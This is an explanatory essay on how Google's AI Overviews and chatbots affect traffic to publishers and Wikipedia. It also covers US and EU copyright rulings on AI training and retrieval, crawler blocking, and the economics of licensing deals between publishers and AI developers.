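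Since May 2024, Google has shown Americans AI Overviews, short summaries that a model writes from web pages, above many of its search results. Google argues that the links in them help people find good pages, which was reasonable to expect given the evidence from Google News. Calzada and Gil's *What do news aggregators do?* (2020) found that visits to Spanish news sites fell when Google News closed in Spain, so its lists of headlines had evidently been sending readers to those sites. But a headline makes people want to read the article, whereas a summary may tell them all they wanted to know.

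*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested this with 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, chosen at random, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

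| Type of search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches that triggered no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When Overviews appeared, they cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that ended without any such click from 54% to 72%. Agarwal and Sen later revised the 38% to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. However, the researchers didn't randomise position, so the difference may be due to the kinds of questions that get Overviews lower down.

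Averaged over all searches, the figures in the table imply that Google sends websites about 16% fewer visitors, not 38% fewer, because only about 42% of searches triggered an Overview. People didn't make up for the fall by searching more. Google has also claimed that the remaining visits are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left.

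*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI Overview. A second experiment, by Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa (2026), also found that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers without improving users' experience.

Two weeks of desktop searches can't show how Overviews affect a website over many months. Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to study Wikipedia, comparing visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. If people lose interest in a subject, or in Wikipedia generally,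 visits should fall in both languages, so any extra fall in English after May 2024 is probably an effect of the Overviews.

The average English article got 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 after it, a fall of 15.7%. But the average German article also lost 10.8%, and German readers mostly had no Overviews. The estimate compares what remained in each language:

(3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) ≈ 0.945

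That is a fall of about 5.5% because of the Overviews. A similar comparison with French gave 4.8%. Wikipedia would have overstated the effect of Overviews nearly threefold if it had blamed them for its entire decline, and other websites could do the same.

This estimate is smaller than the experiment's partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by roughly 13%, which is close to the experiment's 16%. The estimate also depends on which language is used for comparison. Using Japanese articles instead of German ones gives a fall of 16.5%, though over fewer months and with a less similar audience. The German result holds only if the gap between the two languages would otherwise have shifted each month by no more than about 40% of the largest monthly shift before May. The direction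 of the effect seems secure, but its exact size is uncertain. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes a fall of about 15% for Wikipedia, which the October 2026 version of the study no longer supports.

The evidence that chatbots reduce visits to websites is weaker. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked browsing on American households' desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. But people also use ChatGPT to draft letters and do sums, and most of those sessions would not have led to a visit anyway. A chatbot reduces visits only when people use it instead of a search that would have led to one.

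Shi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's web search reduces conventional searches, using OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to open the feature to people without an account. They compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The study's July 2026 version found a 9.4% fall in conventional searches, according to the trade site PPC Land, but the November version found no detectable change overall. Households that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by about 36%. The estimate for heavier searchers was an increase, but it was very imprecise. The fall among lighter searchers needs confirming, because it appears in half of the sample but not in the whole. The data are also old for such a fast-growing product. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

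Publishers' own figures look much worse than any of these estimates. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), the analytics company Chartbeat found that page views from Google Search fell by 34% at its clients' sites between December 2024 and December 2025, while chatbots supplied less than 1% of page views. A 16% effect would explain only about half of that fall, so other causes probably contributed. Google had been answering questions on its own pages for years before AI Overviews, with boxes of facts and extracts from websites. The trend also isn't uniform. For search terms with an Overview, the share of searches without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to figures from the marketing software company Semrush cited by the trade publication AdExchanger.

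AI answers don't always reduce reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) studied AI answers in a search tool for one news publisher's own archive. Readers opened fewer articles per search but searched more, so each read slightly more articles overall. The publisher benefited from the extra searches because they took place in its own archive. If people search more on Google or ChatGPT, the extra activity may stay on those services and not reach publishers' sites.

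Reddit may also have gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, which found that more people commented in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Overviews cite Reddit unusually often. People also have to visit Reddit to join a discussion, but they don't need to visit Wikipedia to learn a simple fact.

### What does a lost visit cost?

Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so losing visits costs it no advertising income. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan nevertheless worked out what a similar site with advertisements would lose. Their estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month. They assumed that each lost visit meant one lost page view, and valued the page views like this:

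Income per 1,000 page views = advertisements per page × share of slots filled × publisher's share of the money × price per 1,000 advertisements

- Low estimate: 5.22 × 75% × 70% × $3.28 = $8.99
- High estimate: 5.22 × 90% × 70% × $9.37 = $30.81

For 100 million page views, that comes to $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month, or $10.8 million to $37.1 million a year.

These figures only illustrate the possible scale of such losses. The number of advertisements comes from a 2020 study of news sites, and the prices come from an advertising benchmark that includes connected television. The annual total assumes that an effect measured over eight months would last for twelve. The calculation leaves out subscriptions, sales, and any further pages a visitor would have read. Wikipedia mainly risks losing readers who might have become donors or editors, and the calculation doesn't put a price on that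 loss.

The calculation does show that a single visit is worth only one to three cents. Suppose the radio blog carried advertisements and got 10,000 visits a month from Google. Losing 16% of them would cost the blogger between $14 and $49 a month, and probably less, since a small blog is unlikely to earn that much per visit. That loss wouldn't decide whether a hobbyist kept writing. A site with 10 million visits a month from Google would lose between $14,000 and $49,000 a month, enough to pay several reporters.

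Agarwal and Sen found that the visitors who still clicked through to a site didn't stay longer on average, which suggests that the missing visitors weren't the least valuable ones, who would have glanced at one fact and left. If they had been, the site's income might have fallen less than its traffic. Income could fall by more than the advertising figures show. Agarwal and Sen note that visits help a publisher win subscribers, learn what its audience wants and become known, and that licence fees might replace some of the advertising money but none of these benefits.

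No study in this literature measures how AI answers affect publishers' incomes overall, so the evidence is mainly individual cases. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". These losses are serious, but large losses are more likely to make the news, and the explanations come from the companies themselves.

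The review's best-known example is Business Insider, which cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, about two years into that period, so they may have contributed to the later part of the fall but can't have caused the earlier part.

A publisher's losses also don't automatically affect its writers. A staff reporter earns the same salary whether an article gets 1,000 views or 10,000, but may lose all of it if the newspaper cuts jobs. A blogger who owns the site is affected immediately by each lost visit, but may have much less at stake.

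### Do people write less?

The most widely cited evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two 2024 studies that together report lower participation and fewer questions on the site after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022: *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* by Burtch, Lee and Chen, and *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs.

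Stack Overflow's decline is a real loss of public writing, but it isn't clearly a loss of incentive. Programmers used to post questions there because they were stuck and had nobody better to ask. Now they can ask a chatbot, so they need the site less, but they haven't lost income or recognition. The people who write the answers may well lose interest later, when they have fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to impress. But paying them wouldn't bring back the questions, so the decline is weaker evidence for paying writers than it first appears.

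Wikipedia provides a better test, because its editors write for readers and don't get paid. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, popular, recently created articles lost more views if they resembled what ChatGPT would write. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. Some older evidence suggests that audiences matter to editors. *Group size and incentives to contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that when the authorities in mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, contributors elsewhere wrote less. But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers, and it cut off a large part of the audience at once. Editors might never notice a 5% loss of search visits.

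People may also write less because they object to what developers do with their work, even if they lose no readers. Peukert and colleagues (2025) studied Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free, after it released some of them for AI development. Photographers whose pictures were released were more likely than others to leave the site, and they uploaded fewer new pictures. This is probably the most direct evidence that AI training itself can discourage people from contributing. However, the study covers only photographs on one platform, and photographers who leave Unsplash may publish elsewhere.

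Much writing would probably survive a loss of readers. A radio hobbyist blogs for fun. A manufacturer publishes repair instructions to help sell its radios, and may be glad if a chatbot repeats the instructions. Academics write to get jobs and earn the respect of other academics, and governments publish because the law requires it. Writing that costs money to produce and is funded by visits, such as news reporting, product tests and travel guides, is most at risk.

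AI also reduces the time it takes to write. A travel writer who can produce a guide in half the time can earn less from each guide without earning less per hour. This helps most when drafting takes up the bulk of the work. It doesn't save a reporter time at a council meeting or a reviewer time testing ten radios. Writers who rely on the same language models may also produce more similar work, a possibility that *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) includes in an economic model of creators' effort.

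Even if people write less, readers may not be worse off. A summary that saves somebody a visit also saves them time, and few readers would notice if half of the web's thousands of nearly identical pages on removing wine stains disappeared. But if the only reporter covering a town council quit, residents would find it much harder to learn what the council had decided, and chatbots would have no reporting to summarize. Counting articles or visits doesn't distinguish between these losses.

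It is also unclear how much readers gain from the summaries. When Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants at the end of the two weeks, those who had lost their Overviews said they were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. This suggests that the gain from Overviews is small, though a survey could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. People who choose to ask ChatGPT instead of Google presumably find it useful. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say that their study measures lost visits, not whether society is better or worse off.

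### Harm from training and harm from retrieval

The losses that Agarwal and Sen measured come from AI Overviews, which depend on fresh retrieval from websites. Stack Overflow's early losses came from ChatGPT, which couldn't search the web when it launched and answered programmers' questions from what it had learned in training. Shi and colleagues also cite a study of households that began using language models in 2022 and 2023, before ChatGPT Search existed, and gradually made fewer conventional searches. Training can evidently reduce visits to websites even if the model never fetches a page.

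It is much harder to say that an author lost readers because a model was trained on a particular text. If a developer had left the radio blog out of its dataset, the model would have learned to explain capacitors from other sites, and the blogger would have lost the same readers. Any one person's posts add almost nothing to the damage done by training on everybody's. The same is often true of retrieval. If the blogger kept the posts out of AI Overviews, Google could summarise somebody else's. Agarwal and Sen conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get the click whether it opts in or out.

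Retrieval does harm a particular owner directly when nobody else has the information. If a newspaper reveals that a minister took a bribe, the story isn't in the training data of a model trained last year, so a search product can report it only by using the newspaper's article or another outlet's account of it. The newspaper loses readers because its own work is being used, and it can withhold that work. Its advantage lasts until other outlets repeat the story, which may take an hour.

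The distinction affects who would benefit from payment. A fee for each page a model retrieves would mostly reward people who publish things models need to look up, such as news and prices. It would pay nothing to the programmers whose old answers taught ChatGPT to fix code. A fee for training would reach those programmers, or more likely Stack Overflow's owner, but it would pay for work they have already done. It would encourage new work only if people expected AI developers to pay again. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that licences for training also leave retrieval unpaid, so a newspaper could sell its archive to an AI developer and still lose readers every day to summaries of its latest articles. A travel blog that lost most of its visitors to answers built from other people's pages would get little or nothing from either fee.

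## What gives a developer a reason to pay?

Most owners can't make a developer pay, so whether it pays depends on its alternatives. A developer that wants a text can buy a licence, which is the owner's permission to use it on agreed terms. It can also use the text without permission and risk a lawsuit, or use other texts instead. It has a reason to pay only if the licence costs less than either alternative.

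Developers have more reason to pay for a text when the courts or technical barriers make it harder to use without permission, and when the substitutes are worse. Customers and public opinion can also push a developer towards a licence, though probably less strongly.

### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, days apart, in cases against developers that had trained language models on books. Both developers had downloaded pirated copies, and both won on the question of training, but the judges gave different reasons.

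In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on the books was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent "central library" out of pirated copies was not (Goodwin, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models*, 2025).

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria analyzed Meta's downloading of the books together with its training on them, because Meta had downloaded them in order to train. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the use so transformative that the 13 authors could win only by showing decisively that it harmed the market for their books, and they had no evidence of such harm.

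The judges also disagreed about competition. Alsup thought authors could no more complain about competing books written with a model than about schools that teach children to write. Chhabria thought a flood of machine-written books could badly damage the market for human ones, and that training would often be unlawful if authors proved such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes Chhabria's ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use but that Meta won because of "poor lawyering" on the other side.

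Going without a licence could cost a developer very different amounts under the two approaches. Under Alsup's, the developer can buy one copy of each book, scan it and train on it. Under Chhabria's, the source of the copy matters less, but the developer may lose to the next group of authors if they bring economic evidence that training harms the market for their books.

### The $3,000 book

Anthropic had won on training but agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of the pirated library. Judge Alsup had ordered a trial on damages, which could have covered whether the infringement was wilful, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup's Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025). He had also let the three authors sue on behalf of a class of owners, and Anthropic objected that the class had nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To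 Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025).

US law lets owners of registered works claim damages without proving any loss, ordinarily from $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement eventually covered about 482,000 books, so these damages could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Settling for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, removed the risk of a ruinous verdict.

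Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case. Other owners can therefore start from that figure when they ask a developer for money.

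Anthropic's settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, because Anthropic was paying for having pirated the books. If buying and scanning a book cost $20, Anthropic could have had all 482,000 for less than $10 million and, under Alsup's ruling, trained on them lawfully. The settlement also covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no permission for future training. A careful developer would mainly learn from it to buy books instead of pirating them, which would bring authors the royalty on one copy of each.

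The settlement offers even less to the radio blogger. The class included only books whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office, and hardly anyone registers blog posts. Without timely registration, the blogger would have to prove an actual loss, but didn't suffer one.

### Where the American cases stand

American law on training is still unsettled. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts 138 copyright suits against AI companies as of the end of August 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more in November.

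Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first US appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, Ross. Ross, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine for legal questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several passages from court opinions. The drafters took many of the questions from headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to opinions. Ross's search engine showed users only passages from the opinions, which nobody owns.

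On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stresses that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The ruling should help owners whose text goes into a rival product, but it is much less clear that it helps a novelist or a blogger, because a general chatbot has many purposes. The court expressly said that the case didn't involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect owners to rely on it anyway.

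Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection is serious because a headnote has to state a point of law briefly and accurately, often in the court's own language. A broader merger rule would leave developers freer to use short factual texts.

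A legal victory for an owner doesn't always lead to a licence. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross went to a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. An owner that fears a competitor may prefer to refuse it a licence at any price.

The next important decision may come from New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI. In October 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial. In California, Judge Chhabria refused in July to allow the Kadrey authors an early appeal over Meta's downloading, but called the issue difficult and said Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He expected a final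 judgment in one of the Meta cases before long, which would let the Ninth Circuit consider the question. Claims that Meta also distributed pirated books while downloading them are due for a decision in early 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

Developers have a reason not to pay, because signing licences could weaken their fair use defence. Fair use depends partly on harm to the owner's market, and owners say that this includes the market for training licences. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, told the New York court that robust licensing markets already exist. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the trial judge in the Ross case had counted the threat to Westlaw's opportunities to license its data as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument as circular, because owners lose licence fees only if the law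 entitles them to charge for training. If higher courts accept the argument, owners who sue could use every licence a developer has signed as evidence of a licensing market.

### Where the European cases stand

Like Company v. Google is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, which had not ruled by early December 2026. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites funded by advertising. One of them reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article, the summary included a 25-metre pool that the article didn't mention. Like Company sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, separate from the copyright in each article.

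On 3 November 2026, the court received advice from one of its advocates general, senior lawyers whose opinions often influence the judges but don't bind them. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treated the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but answered them provisionally. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, gives the main conclusions:

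- Developers may generally train on protected works under the text-and-data-mining exception, unless the owner has opted out.
- A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots.
- It can also infringe if its answer mirrors how the article presents the story, even in different words, and people then have no need to read the article itself.
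- Chatbots may repeat the facts in an article.
- Publishers don't implicitly consent to this reuse by leaving articles open to everybody.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as bad news for Google, which is true for retrieval, but on training Google got most of what it could have wanted. Szpunar also doubted that the dolphin summary infringed anything. If the judges agree, a European publisher who neither opts out nor blocks crawlers will have little to sell, since developers may train on its articles and report their facts for free. A publisher who does both will have a much better case.

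Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, expected the judgment several months after the opinion, so it will probably come in 2027. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of legal scholars, warned the judges that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign multinationals, without solving the problems of creators' consent and income.

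The Munich ruling on song lyrics and the London ruling on Getty's photographs also came from courts of first instance, and in December 2025 a judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty had already dropped its claim about training itself, because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by choosing where to train, which limits what any one country's courts can do for owners.

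### Blocking crawlers

An owner who can keep a developer out can give it a reason to pay without winning in court. The simplest method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that each crawler may fetch. It works only if the crawler obeys, because the site still sends the page to anyone who asks. With a paywall, the site sends the full text only to subscribers. With bot blocking, the site or a network company such as Cloudflare tries to recognise crawlers by their addresses and behaviour and refuses their requests. Crawlers can disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, so none of these methods is perfect, but paywalls and bot blocking make collection slower and more expensive.

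Blocking can also hurt the owner. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) covers the period between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the arrival of AI Overviews in May 2024. About 75% of the top publishers began blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt at various times from mid-2023. The paper compares the traffic of publishers that had just blocked with that of publishers that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Its main sample is 30 newspaper websites, and some of the analysis extends to the 500 most visited news sites.

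Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. The fall could have been in bot visits, so Zhao and Berman also checked a panel of American households. Human visits fell by about the same amount, but that estimate was less precise. Smaller publishers also seemed to lose visits, though those estimates were imprecise. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

The size of this effect is hard to explain. Chatbots sent publishers very few readers in this period, so Zhao and Berman think the main reason was that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often and people then forgot to visit them. But a model's weights don't change when a newspaper edits its robots.txt, so a model already trained on text about the newspaper would have kept mentioning it for months. Publishers also chose when to block. If some blocked while redesigning their sites or expecting a bad month, the comparison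 would attribute other losses to the block. The study is better evidence that blocking didn't bring readers back than that it drove 7% of them away.

Even so, a loss of that size would weaken a publisher's threat to withhold its work. At the advertising rates that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used for Wikipedia, a site with 10 million visits a month would lose about $6,000 to $22,000 a month by blocking. It would gain nothing unless the block led a developer to pay or kept readers from switching to a chatbot. It also cannot withdraw articles that developers have already collected, so the threat covers only new work.

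Publishers can also make their pages harder to replace. Zhao and Berman found that interactive elements on newspaper pages grew by 68% relative to retail websites, but publishers didn't produce more text. A chatbot can summarise an article about an election more easily than it can reproduce an interactive map of the results. However, advertising and tracking components grew by 50%, so some of the change may have been a response to advertisers more than to AI.

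### Text that is hard to replace

A developer has a reason to pay to get past a barrier only if the text behind it is hard to replace. Losing a text makes a model worse if the text contains something the model can't learn elsewhere, or if users ask about things that only that text covers.

The Ross case gives a rough idea of what a substitute can cost. Ross's contractor used headnotes because they made questions easy to frame, but lawyers could have written the questions from the court opinions alone. If each of the 25,000 questions had taken half an hour at $50 an hour, the substitute would have cost $625,000. Ross would have had no reason to pay Thomson Reuters more than that for a licence, whatever the headnotes had cost to write.

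Developers can count on laws, academic papers and product manuals whether or not they pay, so a threat to withdraw these isn't very credible. Large newspapers with many subscribers are also unlikely to stop publishing because of AI.

Specialised websites run by one person or a small team are more fragile. Their owners often depend on visits, and the sites cover things that larger sources leave out, such as a fault that affects only one make of radio. Models benefit from varied training text, particularly for unusual questions, so losing many of these sites could noticeably reduce the quality of answers, although losing any one usually wouldn't. A developer would have good reason to pay for a site that holds unique information and would otherwise close, but the developer may not learn that the site mattered until it has gone.

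Developers have more reason to pay for new text, because old text can't replace it and a product that answers questions about today's news, prices or court decisions needs it constantly. Search engines used to send sites visitors in return for it. In June 2025, Cloudflare's chief executive said that Google fetched 18 pages from a site for every visitor it sent there, up from about two a decade earlier. The figures were 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. These ratios combine crawling for training with crawling for retrieval, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, if they are even roughly right, an owner who lets AI crawlers in gets almost no readers in return and gives up little by asking for money instead.

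### Customers and reputation

A business that uses a language model may worry that a content owner will sue it over text the model produces. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have therefore promised many business customers that, subject to conditions, they will pay the customer's legal costs and damages if that happens. This promise, called an indemnity, shifts the risk to the developer, which then has more reason to license text or to filter its model's outputs. But customers then have little reason to care where the training text came from, and may stop asking about it.

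Certification appeals to customers who care how a model was trained. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded in 2024, certifies generative models whose developers had permission for the copyrighted works they trained on. A certificate gives developers a reason to pay if customers will pay more for certified models or refuse to use uncertified ones. The incentive is weak if the certified model is much worse, which is likely when its developer has had to leave out most of the web. Developers can also qualify without paying owners, by training only on out-of-copyright and freely licensed text.

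Avoiding bad publicity may be another reason to pay. Most people in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training without explicit consent, but the question was about what companies should be allowed to do, not whether respondents would stop using their products. A developer that wants a better reputation will probably sign licences with famous newspapers and publishers, because those deals make the news. Paying 10,000 bloggers would take a lot of administration and impress fewer people.

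### The most a developer would pay

The most a developer would pay for a licence is the smaller of two amounts:

- Cost of using the text without a licence = chance of losing in court × damages + legal costs
- Cost of doing without the text = value of the text − (value of the best substitute − price of that substitute)

Suppose a specialist publisher has an archive of 100,000 separately registered reports on electronics. A developer would earn an extra $40 million with the archive. With the best substitute, which costs $5 million, it would earn an extra $25 million, so doing without the archive would cost it $40 million − ($25 million − $5 million) = $20 million. If it used the reports without permission and lost in court, it would owe $3,000 per report, or $300 million in total. Defending the case would cost $5 million whether it won or lost.

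For the radio blog, we assume that the posts give the developer $2 of value beyond what other sites supply, and that the blogger has a one in 10,000 chance of suing and winning $3,000, which is a high estimate for unregistered posts.

| Text | Cost of using it without a licence | Cost of doing without | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, 10% chance of losing in court | $35 million | $20 million | $20 million |
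| Archive, 1% chance of losing in court | $8 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| Archive behind a barrier that keeps crawlers out | Not possible | $20 million | $20 million |
| Radio blog | $0.30 | $2 | $0.30 |

If judges made it clear that training is usually fair use, the most the archive's owner could charge would fall from $20 million to $8 million. An effective barrier against crawlers would raise it back to $20 million, which helps explain why owners block crawlers while they are also suing. Neither stronger copyright nor a better barrier could push the price above $20 million, because the developer would then buy the substitute.

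These are upper limits, and the actual price also depends on the least the owner would accept. If licensing the archive would cost the publisher $25 million in lost subscriptions, no price would suit both sides. If it would cost the publisher nothing, they could agree on any price up to the limit, depending on how patient each side was and what other deals it could make.

The blogger would get nothing, because drawing up even a simple contract costs more than 30 cents. The archive has more leverage partly because it is bigger, but also because a single owner holds all its reports. If 1,000 separate owners each held 100 of them, the developer could do without any one owner's reports at almost no cost, since the other 99,900 would contain nearly the same information. Each owner would have about as little leverage as the blogger, even though losing all the reports would cost the developer $20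 million. Small owners therefore need to bargain together, which is the main attraction of a collective licence.

### Leaving it to other developers

Developers as a group may also pay too little for useful text to keep being written. Suppose reporting on a region's town councils costs $60 million a year, and local newspapers can no longer cover this cost from readers and advertisers. If each of four developers would earn an extra $30 million a year from having the reports, together they would gain $120 million, twice the cost. But no developer would pay $60 million alone to earn $30 million.

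If all four developers split the $60 million cost equally, each would pay $15 million and come out $15 million ahead. But if three of them paid $20 million each, the fourth could use the reports for free and keep its whole $30 million benefit. Each developer would like the others to pay, and if they all wait, the newspapers close and all four lose. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The problem is worse when the benefit comes years later, as with the variety of text available for training future models, because a developer under pressure to release its next model has little reason to fund writing that its rivals will also collect.

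Blocking solves part of the problem. If the newspapers could block every developer that didn't pay, each developer would have a reason to pay up to $30 million. But once other outlets have repeated the news that a council is selling its park, a developer that paid nothing can retrieve it from those outlets. Blocking works better for content that loses most of its value in a short summary, such as a database of repair instructions or a long investigation.

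An exclusive licence would also stop rivals from benefiting for free, at least from the text itself. But a developer would have to earn more than $60 million from being the only one with the council reports, and people using the other three companies' chatbots would get worse answers about their towns.

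## How do voluntary licences and access fees work?

A voluntary licence requires both the owner and the developer to agree. Large publishers and platforms mostly negotiate their own contracts with developers, known as direct deals. A website of any size can instead charge a fee for each page a crawler accesses. Some technology companies run marketplaces where owners offer text on standard terms. A collective licence lets a developer use many owners' works for one payment.

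### Direct deals

*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), a July 2026 report from the network company Cloudflare, counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of such deals, had logged 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Most contracts are confidential, but the main terms of a few are publicly known.

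| Deal | What the developer may do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp with OpenAI, 2024 | Show articles in answers and use them to improve its products | Reportedly over $250 million in five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's services |
| The New York Times with Amazon, 2025 | Show summaries and short excerpts, and train models | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins with a developer reported to be Microsoft, 2024 | Train on selected older nonfiction books for three years | $5,000 a book |
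| Reddit with Google and others, 2024 | Google gets a live feed of posts to display and train on | $203 million in total, over two to three years |

Reddit disclosed its figure when it filed to sell shares to the public. The two newspaper prices come from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. HarperCollins's terms became public after an author posted the offer online.

These sums are large for a single contract but small relative to the recipients' revenue. News Corp takes in about $10 billion a year, so $50 million a year is about half a percent of its revenue. The New York Times gets a little under 1% of its revenue from Amazon. Weiss and colleagues accept that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income that publishers lose when readers stop visiting their sites, even though Cloudflare sells licensing tools and so has an incentive to be optimistic.

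The price also depends on which rights the owner sells. A training licence lets the developer copy the text into a dataset and train a model on it. When the licence ends, the developer can stop using the text for new models, but it can't easily remove what an existing model has learned. A three-year licence may therefore benefit the developer for much longer. HarperCollins's contract reportedly barred the model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, which limits copying of memorized text but doesn't prevent paraphrase.

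A retrieval licence lets a product fetch an article and base an answer on it, and a display licence lets it show some of the article to the user. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) describes a deal under which Microsoft's Copilot shows headlines, snippets and summaries from *The Sydney Morning Herald* and other Australian papers and sends users to the papers for the full story. Nine, which owns the papers, has not disclosed the price. If an owner ends a deal like this, the product loses that owner's new articles, which it needs to stay current.

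Kelly has found that the deals increasingly leave out training. Developers may have become more confident that training is fair use, or they may already have the archives they want and need only new articles. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that retrieval is useless without a trained model, so a publisher who charges only for retrieval isn't paid for the text used to train the model. It warns that publishers who accept current terms may be giving up larger claims that courts haven't yet decided.

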